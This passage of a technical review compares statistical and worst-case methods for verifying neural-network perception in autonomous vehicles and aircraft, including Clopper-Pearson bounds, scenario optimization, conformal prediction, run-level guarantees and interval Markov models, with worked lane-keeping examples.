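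Even the exact bound is valid only if the engineer doesn't use the results to decide when to stop sampling. Budde and colleagues warn that it is unsound to repeat the Clopper-Pearson calculation after every sample and stop once the interval is narrow enough. Suppose an engineer plans for 688 clean frames, sees one violation, and extends the test to 920 frames to pass under the one-violation rule. A camera whose true violation rate is 1% then has about a 0.17% chance of passing, not the intended 0.1%, and each further extension raises that chance.

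Counting can handle frames in which the network finds no lane, because the engineer can count them as violations. It can also be done separately for different parts of the lane. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) divides the states into bins, computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each, and divides the permitted chance of error equally among the bins so that all the intervals hold at once. With ten strips across the lane, each 20 cm wide, β falls to one in 10,000 per strip. Bounding the violation rate at 1% in every strip, including those at the lane edges, then takes 917 frames without a violation in each strip, or 9,170 in all. An overall rate of 1% would allow a rate of 10% in one strip if a tenth of the frames came from there.

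### Choosing the bound from the data

All of these formulas require the engineer to choose the bound before looking at the data. Li and colleagues fitted their landing contract to the same samples they used to measure its conformance, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this reuse. In their later simulations, 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs satisfied the contract, which is some reassurance, although outputs from the same landing are not independent.

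Scenario optimization chooses a bound from data and still provides a guarantee. Each sampled case, called a scenario, becomes a constraint, and the method finds the best solution that satisfies them all. For a single error bound, that solution is the smallest b such that |v| ≤ b on every sampled frame, which is the largest error seen, 0.62 m.

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, set out the central theorem, which Campi and Garatti published in 2008. It applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. If the computer chooses n quantities from N independent samples, then

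Pᴺ(V > ε) ≤ B(n − 1, N, ε)

With n = 1, the right-hand side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same as in the clean-sample formula, so choosing b from the data does not weaken the guarantee in this case. If q is the error that exactly 1% of all frames exceed, the chosen b falls below q only if every sampled error does, and the probability of that is 0.99ᴺ.

So at 99.9% confidence, the 1,000 frames show that at most 0.69% of new frames have an error above 0.62 m. The upper bound computed earlier for errors above 0.83 m was also 0.69%. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so the next error above 0.62 m could be 0.63 m or 5 m, and the 21 cm between the largest error seen and the dangerous one does not lower the bound.

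More flexible bounds require more data. An envelope of the form c₀ + c₁·|x|, which widens towards the lane edge, has two quantities to choose and requires 920 frames for the 1% ceiling, while a bound with ten quantities requires about 2,260. For a bound with one quantity, the simpler rule given earlier requires 1,582 frames, although 688 would be enough. The formula would be useless for choosing the weights of a neural network, because they far outnumber the samples and choosing them is not a convex problem. Engineers therefore train the network on other data first and use fresh samples only to choose the few quantities in the bound.

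The number of quantities matters because at most n samples determine the solution. In the single-bound case, only the frame with the largest error determines the bound b, so removing any other frame leaves b unchanged. A new frame breaks the bound only if its error is the largest of all N + 1, which has probability 1/(N + 1). In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) give a general upper bound of (r + n)/(N + 1) on the average violation rate, where r is the number of samples the engineer has discarded.

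If one of the 1,000 frames had an error of 1.5 m, the largest error would be useless as a bound. The engineer could drop that frame and use the second-largest error, but the sum in the theorem must then run to r + n − 1 instead of n − 1, which raises the ceiling from 0.69% to 0.92%. For problems with several quantities, the engineer must also follow a prescribed procedure for choosing which samples to drop.

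Many perception systems report more than one number. LaneNet, for example, reports a distance and an angle. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, combines separate bounds by adding their violation rates and adding their chances of being wrong. To get a combined violation rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence, each bound can be allowed half the violation rate and half the chance of being wrong, which requires 1,517 frames. Treating the pair as one scenario problem with n = 2 requires only 920. Both methods use the largest error of each kind as the bound, so the saving comes entirely from the proof. Calafiore's rule is still useful when the bounds come from different methods or separate teams.

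### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each case a score that measures how badly the system did, and sets the bound at one of the scores in a calibration set. For perception, the score can be the size of the error, |v|. To keep the violation rate at α with N calibration cases, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 frames and α = 5%, this is the 951st smallest error.

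The proof uses only ranks. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the combined order. It exceeds the 951st smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top 50 positions, which has probability 50/1,001, or just under 5%. Exchangeability always holds for independent draws from one distribution but generally fails for successive frames from one drive, so extending the method to whole runs takes extra work.

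Suppose the 951st smallest error in the sample is 0.31 m. The chance that the next frame's error exceeds 0.31 m is then at most 5%, and the vehicle has at least a 95% chance of staying within about 0.37 m of the centre on that step. Larger errors could still be dangerous, so a safety argument would use a much smaller α. The smallest α that 1,000 frames allow is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the bound is then the largest error in the sample, 0.62 m.

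The conformal figure of 0.1% is much lower than the 0.69% that the scenario formula gives for the same bound on the same data. Both are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Some of those sets contain unusually large errors and give a cautious bound, while others give one that is too tight. The 0.69% is an upper limit that holds for all but one in a thousand of those sets.

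*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives the distribution of coverage, the share of new cases within the bound, for a given calibration set. It is

coverage ~ Beta(N + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(N + 1)·α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 frames and α = 5%, l is 50. The mean coverage is 95.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and 95% of calibration sets have coverage between about 93.6% and 96.3%. Nearly half fall short of 95%, and the engineer can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

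The variation is much more serious for small sets. If the bound is the largest error in the set, 99 frames are enough for an average violation rate of 1%. But about 37% of such sets give a bound whose true violation rate is above 1% (0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37).

An engineer can get a guarantee for their particular calibration set by using a larger error as the bound. For 99.9% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, the 971st smallest of the 1,000 errors replaces the 951st. If the 971st is 0.35 m, the bound is only 4 cm wider. Conformal prediction used this way is no weaker than the scenario approach. A safety case would probably need this version, because a vehicle on the road uses a bound from one calibration set rather than an average over many.

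### How the methods compare

The exact methods are closely related. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that conformal prediction is a scenario problem with one quantity, in which the engineer discards the scores above the chosen score. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes* contains a similar proof. For each method, the chance that the violation rate exceeds ε is at most B(k, N, ε), where k is the number of violations for Clopper-Pearson, r + n − 1 for the scenario approach, and the number of calibration scores above the chosen score for conformal prediction. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that another group's scenario-based method for estimating probabilities was a weaker version of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934.

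The table gives the cost of a 1% figure, at 99.9% confidence where the method has a confidence level.

| Method | Assumptions | Promise | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent samples; bound fixed in advance | Violation rate at most 1 point above the observed share | 34,539 |
| Multiplicative Chernoff | As above, with no violations seen | Violation rate at most 1% | 1,382 |
| Clopper-Pearson | Independent samples; bound fixed in advance | Violation rate at most 1% | 688 with no violations; 920 with one |
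| Scenario optimization | Independent samples; bound fitted by solving a convex problem | Violation rate at most 1% | 688 for one quantity; 920 for two; about 2,260 for ten |
| Conformal prediction, standard | Exchangeable cases; scoring rule fixed in advance | Violation rate at most 1% on average over calibration sets | 99 |
| Conformal prediction, for one calibration set | Independent samples; scoring rule fixed in advance | Violation rate at most 1% | 688 |

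Differences in the number of frames required come mostly from what each method guarantees and how tight its formula is, and hardly at all from the data. An engineer who has a trained network and needs to set a single error bound would need 688 frames with any of the exact methods. The number is small because the target is modest. It allows the camera's error to exceed the bound on 1% of frames, which would make the camera useless in a moving car if those errors were dangerous.

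### Removing the inner probability

All of these methods except standard conformal prediction give PAC guarantees, which limit the violation rate to at most ε with confidence 1 − β. More data can reduce both ε and β, but no finite sample can reduce ε to zero. Samari and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable in some safety-critical applications, because the rare violations it allows could be critical.

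The inner statement can cover much more than one frame. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use sampled disturbances to certify a set of starting states. With confidence 1 − β, a system that starts anywhere in the certified set stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume known dynamics and independent disturbances that stay within a known bounded set. They also prove that the chance of staying safe forever is positive only if the safe region contains a smaller set that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. In the lane example with the original controller, if errors on different frames are independent and each has any chance of exceeding 0.83 m, the vehicle will eventually leave its lane. A claim about unlimited time therefore needs some worst-case bound, even when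 most of the argument is statistical.

Samari and colleagues describe how to remove the inner probability by assuming a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the error can change as conditions change. The engineer takes samples on a grid so that every possible case is within a distance ρ of a sampled one. The error anywhere is then at most the largest sampled error plus L·ρ. If that sum is below the safety threshold, no case violates the threshold. The result also has no confidence level, because the samples are not random.

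Suppose that, with lighting and everything else fixed, the camera's error depends only on the vehicle's offset and changes by at most 2 m per metre of offset. The lane is 2 m wide, so ten evenly spaced measurements can put every point within 10 cm of a measured one. If the largest of the ten errors is 0.62 m, the error is at most 0.82 m everywhere in the lane. Ten frames are then enough to establish a worst-case envelope, whereas after 688 random frames the violation rate could still be as high as 1%.

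The assumption also helps with random samples. If the 1,000 frames came from offsets spread evenly across the lane, the error exceeds 0.62 m on at most 0.69% of the lane's width, or 1.4 cm. Every point in that region is within 1.4 cm of a point where the bound holds, so the error is at most about 0.65 m anywhere in the lane. This new bound still has a confidence level of 99.9%, since the frames could have been unrepresentative, but it no longer has a violation rate.

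Realistic problems have many more dimensions, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. Ten values each for offset, heading, speed, fog, brightness and sun angle already make a million combinations, and a real road varies in ways that no such list covers. The Lipschitz constant L is a greater difficulty, because assuming one rules out the camera that Dean and Recht constructed, which is accurate everywhere except at a single point. A real camera may work well until glare hides the lane markings and then fail abruptly. An engineer who estimates L from sampled frames finds only the steepest change in the sample, and a steeper change elsewhere would allow the rare violations that the assumption was meant to exclude.

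## The case for a statistical bound inside a worst-case proof

In the mixed position, engineers sample the perception error, because nobody can fully model what a camera will record, and prove the rest of the safety argument. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers obtain a high-confidence error bound from data, then compute reachable sets as if the bound were certain.

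Using a statistical bound inside a worst-case proof avoids the input-space model that a fully worst-case argument tends to require, and it uses the known dynamics, which purely statistical methods ignore. The two parts are hard to join because a worst-case proof about a run requires the bound to hold on every frame of that run, but samples of single frames show only how often it holds on one frame.

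### From frames to runs

Suppose the camera's error exceeds 0.83 m on one frame in 1,000, and a run lasts 90 frames, or three seconds of video at 30 frames per second. With the original controller, one such error puts the vehicle out of its lane, so a run fails if it contains at least one bad frame. The average run contains 0.09 bad frames. If c is the average number of bad frames in the runs that have any, then

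share of runs that fail = 0.09 / c

If bad frames always fill a whole run, c is 90 and only 0.1% of runs fail. The failure rate reaches its maximum of 9% when no run contains more than one bad frame, so that c is 1. The union bound gives the same figure, since it says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. If frames are independent, the failure rate is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6%, which is close to the maximum because two bad frames rarely fall in the same run. Glare that spoils ten frames at a time would make 0.9% of runs fail.

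Sampling more single frames does not narrow this range. The engineer in the earlier example took one frame from each of 1,000 drives. More data of that kind would make the estimate of the one-in-a-thousand rate more precise but would provide no information about c, because no two frames come from the same drive.

Even the 9% bound holds only if the sampled frames resemble those the vehicle meets. If the engineer samples evenly across the lane but all the bad frames come from one tenth of it, a vehicle that stays in that tenth could fail on up to 90% of its frames.

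Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, which simulates a robot following the centreline of a taxiway. For each image, the perception system reports a set of possible positions, and conformal prediction ensures that the set contains the true position with a chosen probability of up to 99.5%. A "shield" then permits only actions that are acceptable for every position in the set. The paper leaves a guarantee for whole runs to future work. The single-step guarantee is also incomplete, because the calibration images come from an unshielded system, and the shield changes the robot's actions and therefore the images that follow.

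Even for a robot with perfect perception, the bound on risk grows with the length of the run. Scarbro and colleagues prove that such a robot's chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the risk the shield tolerates for each action. The proof assumes that the shield always leaves at least one action available. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in their tests, the bound for 30 steps is 96%.

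### Contracts checked one output at a time

The aircraft-landing study by Li and colleagues puts a frame-level statistic inside a worst-case theorem. Their algorithm searches for a perception contract as follows:

1. Draw states and environments at random, and record the perception system's output for each.
2. Fit one curve to the outputs, to serve as the centre of the contract, and another for its radius, so that a chosen share of outputs falls inside.
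3. Compute the reachable set, assuming that any output inside the contract can occur.
4. If the whole set stays within the safety requirement, stop. If part of it leaves, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove some environments and fit again. If all of it leaves at some time, report a counterexample.

For landing, the algorithm needed 12 rounds of refinement, and 92.4% of 40,000 samples satisfied the final contract. The computed reachable set lay inside the safety requirement.

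The theorem that links the contract to safety works one step at a time, as the worst-case proofs do, so it covers a whole landing only if every output satisfies the contract. After a single violation, the aircraft may be in a state the calculation did not include, and the theorem does not cover the rest of that landing. Li and colleagues state their conclusion on the condition that the perception system conforms. A conformance of 92.4% does not meet that condition, and it does not make the conclusion 92.4% certain.

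Each of their 30 test landings produced about 1,000 outputs, and 410 of the roughly 30,000 total fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. These published totals don't show how many landings the theorem covers. If all 410 came from the one landing that left the reachable set, it covers the other 29, but if they were spread over all 30, it covers none.

All 30 landings were still safe. A controller can often correct for a bad estimate at the next step, and a computed reachable set usually contains some slack. But where the contract failed, the evidence for safety comes from the landings, not the proof. At 99.9% confidence, 30 safe landings rule out only failure rates above about 21%.

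The drone study is further from the theorem's condition. Its perception system was so sensitive to the environment that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance, and after 23 rounds of refinement they measured 72.4%. In 20 simulated flights, 93.6% of outputs satisfied the contract and every flight stayed inside the reachable set. The drone's estimator also combines each image with earlier ones, so the same position and lighting can produce different outputs on different flights. The contract, however, treats the output as depending only on the current state and environment. Li and colleagues partly allowed for this by sampling along the intended flight path.

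Even the frame-level guarantee for landing is not strictly valid, because Li and colleagues fitted and checked the contract on the same samples. A flexible enough pair of curves could contain nearly all of those samples but few new ones.

In this case, the error is probably small. If engineers fit only a single radius around a centre fixed in advance, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives the same formula for all radii at once, so choosing the radius from the data does not weaken the guarantee. The landing contract has more freedom because its centre and radius both vary with the state, but 40,000 samples leave little room for overfitting unless the curves are very flexible. The algorithm also makes repeated attempts and keeps the first contract that passes the proof. Allowing for 13 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of a misleading sample, would lower the confidence from 99.9%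 to 98.7%. The simplest remedy is to fit the contract to one set of samples and check it on a separate set of 34,539. That would make the frame-level guarantee valid, but the guarantee would still cover only single outputs.

The contracts did separate good conditions from bad ones. In environments the algorithm had removed, 8 of 10 simulated landings and 19 of 20 drone flights violated their safety requirements. An engineer could use that result to decide when a system should operate, even without a valid proof for the conditions that remain.

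An engineer can state the theorem's condition as a probability over runs, counting a run as conforming only if every output in it satisfies the contract. The step-by-step argument applies to each run separately, so every conforming run is safe. If at least 99% of runs conform, at least 99% are safe, no matter how the bad outputs cluster.

### Bounds that cover a whole run

Geng and colleagues apply this idea to conformal prediction by using the largest error in each run as its single score. In the lane example, the engineer would take a 90-frame run from each of the 1,000 drives and record its largest error. For a 1% chance of violation, the bound is the 991st smallest of these scores. If the bound is 0.70 m, a new run stays in its lane from start to finish with probability at least 99%. Errors within a run can be correlated in any way, because the method only compares one run with another.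 However, 90,000 frames now provide only 1,000 scores.

A single bound for all states can be needlessly loose when the camera is much worse in some places than in others. Suppose the vehicle uses the gentler controller, u = −0.8·y, and errors reach 0.5 m near the lane edges but only 0.2 m within 0.7 m of the centre. With a bound of 0.5 m everywhere, a vehicle that may start anywhere in the lane has a reachable set that shrinks from ±1 m to about ±0.67 m and no further. With separate bounds, the set is the same for the first three steps, after which it is ±0.69 m and lies entirely within the region of small errors. It then shrinks towards ±0.27 m.

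Geng and colleagues prove their guarantee as follows:

1. Divide the states into M regions, and divide the permitted chance of failure α into shares α₁ to α_M that add up to α.
2. For each run and each region, record the largest error that occurred while the system was in that region. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a bound η_i that a new run breaks in region i with probability at most α_i.
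3. By the union bound, a new run breaks one or more of the M bounds with probability at most α.
4. Compute worst-case reachable sets, allowing any error up to η_i whenever the state is in region i.
5. These sets contain every state that errors within the bounds can produce. A run can therefore leave them only after breaking a bound, so it stays inside at every step with probability at least 1 − α.

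The fourth step is an ordinary worst-case calculation without probabilities. The only uncertainty is whether the new run stays within the bounds.

Setting a bound for each region also uses the data better than setting one for each time step. In one of their case studies, Geng and colleagues had 1,500 runs for setting bounds and allowed a 5% chance of failure over 90 steps. Dividing the 5% equally among the steps leaves 0.056% for each, which is below 1/1,501, or 0.067%, the smallest chance of failure for which conformal prediction can give a finite bound from 1,500 runs. Dividing it equally among seven regions leaves 0.71% for each, and if every run visits a region, that region's bound is the tenth-largest score.

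The guarantee has limits that a worst-case envelope does not. Waite and colleagues, who published an earlier version of the method with equal shares for all regions, assume that the calibration runs use the same controller as the final system. A new controller therefore requires new runs. The probability is also an average over starting positions. If one group of positions accounts for 5% of starts, every run from that group could fail without contradicting a 95% guarantee. Because the method is standard conformal prediction, the 95% is also an average over calibration sets.

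The case study is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb out of a valley by first rolling back up the opposite slope. One neural network estimates the car's position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels, and another chooses the thrust. Geng and colleagues blurred the images, which made the perception errors vary strongly with position. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. They chose the regions and set the bounds on separate runs, which avoided the reuse of data that complicates the landing contract.

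They compared their bounds with those of an earlier conformal method, which vary with time instead of position. The table gives each method's best result, measured by the total width of the reachable sets over all steps.

| | Bounds by region (seven regions) | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Total width of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Largest width at any step | 0.115 | 0.177 |
| Test runs with all errors within bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
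| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |

The regional method reduced the total width by about a fifth and took five times as long. Much of the extra time came from reachable sets that straddled a boundary between regions, because the software then had to follow each part separately. The regional method gave a smaller total width than bounds by time only with four or more regions. With two, the total width was above 9, which was much worse. Chance could explain the difference in coverage over 2,000 test runs.

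The gain was much smaller for a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser range measurements. The regional method's reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 m², against 2.469 m² for the best result with bounds by time, and the proven distance from the wall was about 21 cm instead of 20 cm. The controller switches between full left and full right, which caused most of the branching for both methods. Geng and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by merging similar branches. Allowing 300 branches per step instead of 25 increased the proven distance from 9 cm to 21 cm and the calculation time from 49 hours to 212.

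One objection to the mixed method is that the proof may be unnecessary. The calibration runs use the final controller, so the engineer has already observed 1,500 runs of the complete system. If all those runs were safe, the clean-sample formula would put the failure rate below 0.46% at 99.9% confidence, without any reachability analysis. The mixed method guaranteed only a failure rate below 5%. Geng and colleagues could have set a lower target, but the bounds would have been wider and the proof harder.

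The proof covers every sequence of errors within the bounds, including sequences that occurred in none of the 1,500 runs, and it shows where the system could go as well as whether it fails. An engineer can use the same error bounds to check a new safety requirement, such as a narrower lane, even if no recorded run came near the new limit. But if the engineer only needs to know how often this system fails under the sampled conditions, counting failures takes less work and can give a stronger answer.

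Run-level statistics could also connect other proofs to real systems. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned model that generates an image from each state, and computes reachable sets for this artificial loop. Its guarantees hold only for that loop. As future work, the paper suggests statistically bounding the distance between real and modelled runs. If that distance stayed below 10 cm throughout 99% of runs, for example, widening every reachable set by 10 cm would give a guarantee for 99% of real runs.

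### Interval Markov models

The methods so far give no guarantee once a perception error exceeds the bound, even though many systems can tolerate an occasional violation. A car approaching an obstacle can fail to detect it in several frames and still brake in time. Interval Markov models include such errors and estimate how often they lead to a crash.

A Markov chain has a list of states and a probability for each move between them, and the next move depends only on the current state. In an interval Markov decision process, each probability only has to lie within an interval estimated from samples. Some moves have no assigned probability, and an adversary chooses them to represent the worst case. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of safety over all the adversary's choices and all the probabilities within the intervals.

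Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues apply this to automatic braking in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. Their perception system only reports whether it detects an obstacle. They take the Clopper-Pearson intervals described earlier, one for each bin of distances to the obstacle, and widen each interval to allow for differences within its bin. They combine these intervals with a worst-case model of the car and its controller, which includes every next state the car could reach from anywhere in a bin.

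The widening is necessary because a Clopper-Pearson interval covers only the average within a bin. In a test with an artificial detector, Cleaveland and colleagues set the detection probability at distance x to 1/(1 + e^(0.1·(x − 35))), which is 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. Sampling evenly between those distances gives an average of 50%. With enough data, the Clopper-Pearson interval narrows around that average and excludes the true 38% at 40 m. They therefore fit a smooth logistic curve to all the data and widen each interval, in both directions, by the amount the curve changes across the bin, which is about 24 percentage points here.

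The proof assumes that the true detection probability varies within a bin by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their case studies, and they leave a theoretical treatment to future work. The assumption could fail if, for example, a detector works at 40 m, fails at 35 m because of a reflection and works again at 30 m. A logistic curve with distance as its only input would miss this failure because it can only rise or only fall as distance increases. The assumption resembles the Lipschitz constant that turns sampled errors into a worst-case envelope, because in both cases the data cannot exclude a sharp change between samples.

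For the main test, they used the YOLO11 object detector in the CARLA driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 images in 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m away. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs, or 66% (95% confidence interval 62% to 70%).

The full method's range for the probability of safety contained the observed result at every bin width tested. A version without the widening step succeeded only with small bins, and an older method that used simple averages without confidence intervals never did. These results, from a braking system that was plainly unsafe, support the method as a way of measuring risk. However, the ranges can be wide. Cleaveland and colleagues describe those in the artificial-detector test as quite conservative for larger bins.

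The images also provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples would. A 5 m bin contains about 4,300 images, but they come from only 500 runs, each contributing eight or nine consecutive images. Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent samples. If consecutive images nearly always give the same result, the intervals are about a third as wide as they should be.

More seriously, the proof gives each state a detection probability that doesn't depend on what happened earlier in the run. Suppose a car has ten frames in which to see an obstacle, and the detector misses it in half of all frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.1%. If the detector always works in good light and never in bad light, and half of all runs take place in each, the chance is 50%. Samples pooled across lighting conditions would give a 50% detection rate in both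 cases, so a Markov model built from that rate would predict 0.1% in both.

In the lane example, one bad frame was enough to cause a failure, so clustering made failures rarer by concentrating the bad frames in a few runs. The braking car fails only after many misses, so clustering makes failures more common by making long series of misses more common. An engineer therefore can't tell whether the independence assumption is cautious without knowing how the system responds to repeated errors.

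The intervals provide some protection, because the model remains valid if the detection probability, given everything that has happened in the run so far, stays within its interval at every step. A wide interval may cover small effects of lighting or earlier frames, but it would not cover a detector that fails for a whole run. The braking test provides little evidence about this, because every run had the same obstacle. Changing the speed from 6 to 20 m/s did test whether the model carries over to different driving, and the model passed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a similar interval model in which each state pairs the true situation with the estimated one, so it can represent wrong estimates as well as missed detections.

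Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, used a simpler version of the approach on TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five bins and its heading into three. They counted how often the network confused one bin with another across 11,108 labelled images, and used these rates as probabilities in a Markov chain. For example, the network classified the heading correctly in 4,748 of the 7,035 images (67.5%) in which the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. A model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees.

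With these simple shares, the model checker could analyse 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the chance of failure, but couldn't get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. For the intervals, they left out errors that never appeared in the data. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing well to one side led the network to report the other side, so the model gave that mistake zero probability. But at 99.9% confidence, 2,101 images without the mistake rule out only rates above 0.33%. Cleaveland and colleagues also object that the taxiing model ignores differences within each position bin, which is 3.2 m wide.

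The taxiing study also tested a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal activity and rejects images the network is likely to misread. The guard accepted 82.1% of images. After each rejection, the system could take another image, up to a set limit, and would then hand over to a pilot or another backup. In the model, the guard reduced the chance of failure, and the system rarely reached the limit. But the model treats each new image as independent, which puts the probability of three rejections in a row at 0.6%. If glare causes the first rejection, it will probably affect the next two images as well, and the true probability could be close to 18%.

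Păsăreanu and colleagues call their analysis "average-case" rather than "worst-case", and report that their industrial partner cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities. The partner began retraining the network after seeing which positions and headings it confused. Using the analysis this way relies much less on successive images being independent than a claim about the probability of leaving the taxiway would.

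## Whether a worst-case envelope can be both valid and usable

The worst-case proofs described earlier take the error envelope as given, but someone has to supply one for a real camera. The envelope must be valid, meaning that no error in the stated conditions exceeds it, and usable, meaning that some controller can keep the vehicle safe against every error it allows. Widening an envelope makes it more likely to be valid but harder to use. When Bensalem and colleagues call deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice, they are in effect doubting that any envelope for a neural network on a real road can be both valid and usable.

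### When an envelope is too wide

Suppose the camera in the lane-keeping example can be wrong by up to b in either direction. A vehicle at offset +b with an error of −b produces the report y = 0. So does a vehicle at −b with an error of +b. The controller receives the same report in both cases and has to give the same command u, so the next offsets are

1.2·b + u and −1.2·b + u

These are 2.4·b apart, whatever u is. The lane is 2 m wide, so for any b above 0.83 m, at least one of the two vehicles leaves it. (If b is more than 1 m, the same argument works with vehicles at the two lane edges.) This holds however the controller chooses u, so a neural network would do no better than a simple formula.

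A controller that remembers earlier reports can still fail to tell the two vehicles apart, because errors inside the envelope can hide the difference from the start. Take b = 0.9 m and two vehicles that start 0.9 cm on either side of the centre. As long as they are no more than 1.8 m apart, both cameras can report the point halfway between the vehicles. The vehicles then receive identical commands, and the gap between them grows by a fifth at every step. It reaches 1.72 m after 25 steps and 2.06 m after 26, which is wider than the lane. Memory solves the problem only if the controller knows the exact starting position, in which case this idealized vehicle doesn't need a camera.

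Suppose glare from a low sun makes the network's position estimate wrong by 2 m in one image in ten million. If this glare can occur anywhere in the lane and shift the estimate in either direction, a constant envelope is valid only if b is at least 2 m. No controller can be proved safe with an envelope that wide, however rare the glare is.

Perception error becomes a problem when very different states can produce the same report. An engineer who knew that a camera always reported the vehicle exactly 2 m too far to the right could correct for it, so the size of the error is not quite the right measure. In this example, a controller can keep the vehicle in its lane from one step to the next exactly when the offsets that could have produced each possible report span no more than 2/1.2, or about 1.67 m. It does so by steering as if the vehicle were in the middle of that span.

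### Models of what the camera can see

To prove a narrow envelope, an engineer has to rule out some images in some states. Otherwise the camera at the right-hand edge of the lane could produce the picture it normally takes at the left-hand edge, and even a network that interprets that picture correctly would be wrong by 2 m. An input-space model specifies which images can occur in each state, and software can then bound the network's output over those images. The bound applies to a real camera only if the model includes every image the camera can produce in each state.

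Most such models start from the pinhole camera, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point. A lane marking X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at

column = f·X/Z + w/2

where f is the focal length in pixels and w is the width of the image. With f = 800 and a marking 10 m ahead, moving the vehicle 1.25 cm sideways shifts the marking by one pixel. The full model uses six numbers for the camera's pose (its position and orientation) and first converts each point from the road's coordinates to the camera's. It shows that offsets a centimetre apart may look identical, while offsets on opposite sides of the lane never do if the markings are in view.

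An engineer can check the geometry by photographing a target from surveyed positions. This matters because a camera aimed one degree too far to the side shifts the marking by 14 pixels, which looks like an offset of about 17 cm. The check is fairly easy because the model has few parameters, which a modest number of measurements can determine. But pinhole geometry leaves out brightness, blur, dirt on the lens and anything that blocks the view, so it would not have predicted the glare that made the network fail in the aircraft-landing study.

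#### Scenes composed of moving parts

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, model scenes in which several objects move in different ways. Common tools for verifying neural networks let each pixel vary by a small amount. A slight turn of the camera can change every pixel in the image, so the permitted variation would have to be uselessly large. Estornell and colleagues instead treat the image as a set of cut-out objects laid over a background, each of which turns or shifts as the state changes. Where an object of opacity α covers the background, the value of the pixel is

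(1 − α)·background + α·object

For a range of states, such as an arm angle between 40 and 45 degrees, the software bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the object's motion. It carries these bounds through the neural network to get a range of commands, then through the dynamics to get a range of next states. Repeating the calculation gives reachable sets for several steps. The controllers in this study map pixels directly to commands, so the proof does not require a separate bound on perception error.

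Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks: a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a two-link arm. They say no earlier method could enclose the reachable states under such motions for even one step in the last two tasks. They compare their approach with NNLander-VeriF, an earlier aircraft-landing tool that derives constraints on the image from a continuous range of camera poses but handles only rotation combined with translation.

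Bounding the images of the two-link arm took 2.3 seconds at 10 by 10 pixels and 26 seconds at 100 by 100. LaneNet's images have 13 times as many pixels as the larger size, and a road scene contains far more objects than an image of the arm. The computed sets also grew looser with each step. They tended to be looser for larger images too, though this may be partly because each image size had its own controller.

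The model fits these tasks well because the simulator draws the scenes from a few simple shapes. A real road may contain a shadow or a strip of fresh tar that is missing from the model's list of objects. An engineer could take photographs from known states and check that every pixel falls within its computed bounds. A single pixel outside them would refute the model, but even if every photograph passed, the bounds might not hold for the next one. Estornell and colleagues accept that real-world use would require further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

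#### A network with a proved error bound

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) aim to prove an error bound for a trained network. Their camera views a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. A geometric generative model generates the black-and-white image the camera should capture from any pose. The model has the structure of a neural network, but its parameters come from the object's shape and the camera's optics rather than training.

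They train a second network to recover the pose from the image, and test it on images drawn at a grid of poses. Their theorem says that the error at any pose in the region, including poses between the grid points, is at most

ε + (δ + η)·(L_c·L_n + 1)

where

- ε is the largest error on the grid
- η is the grid spacing
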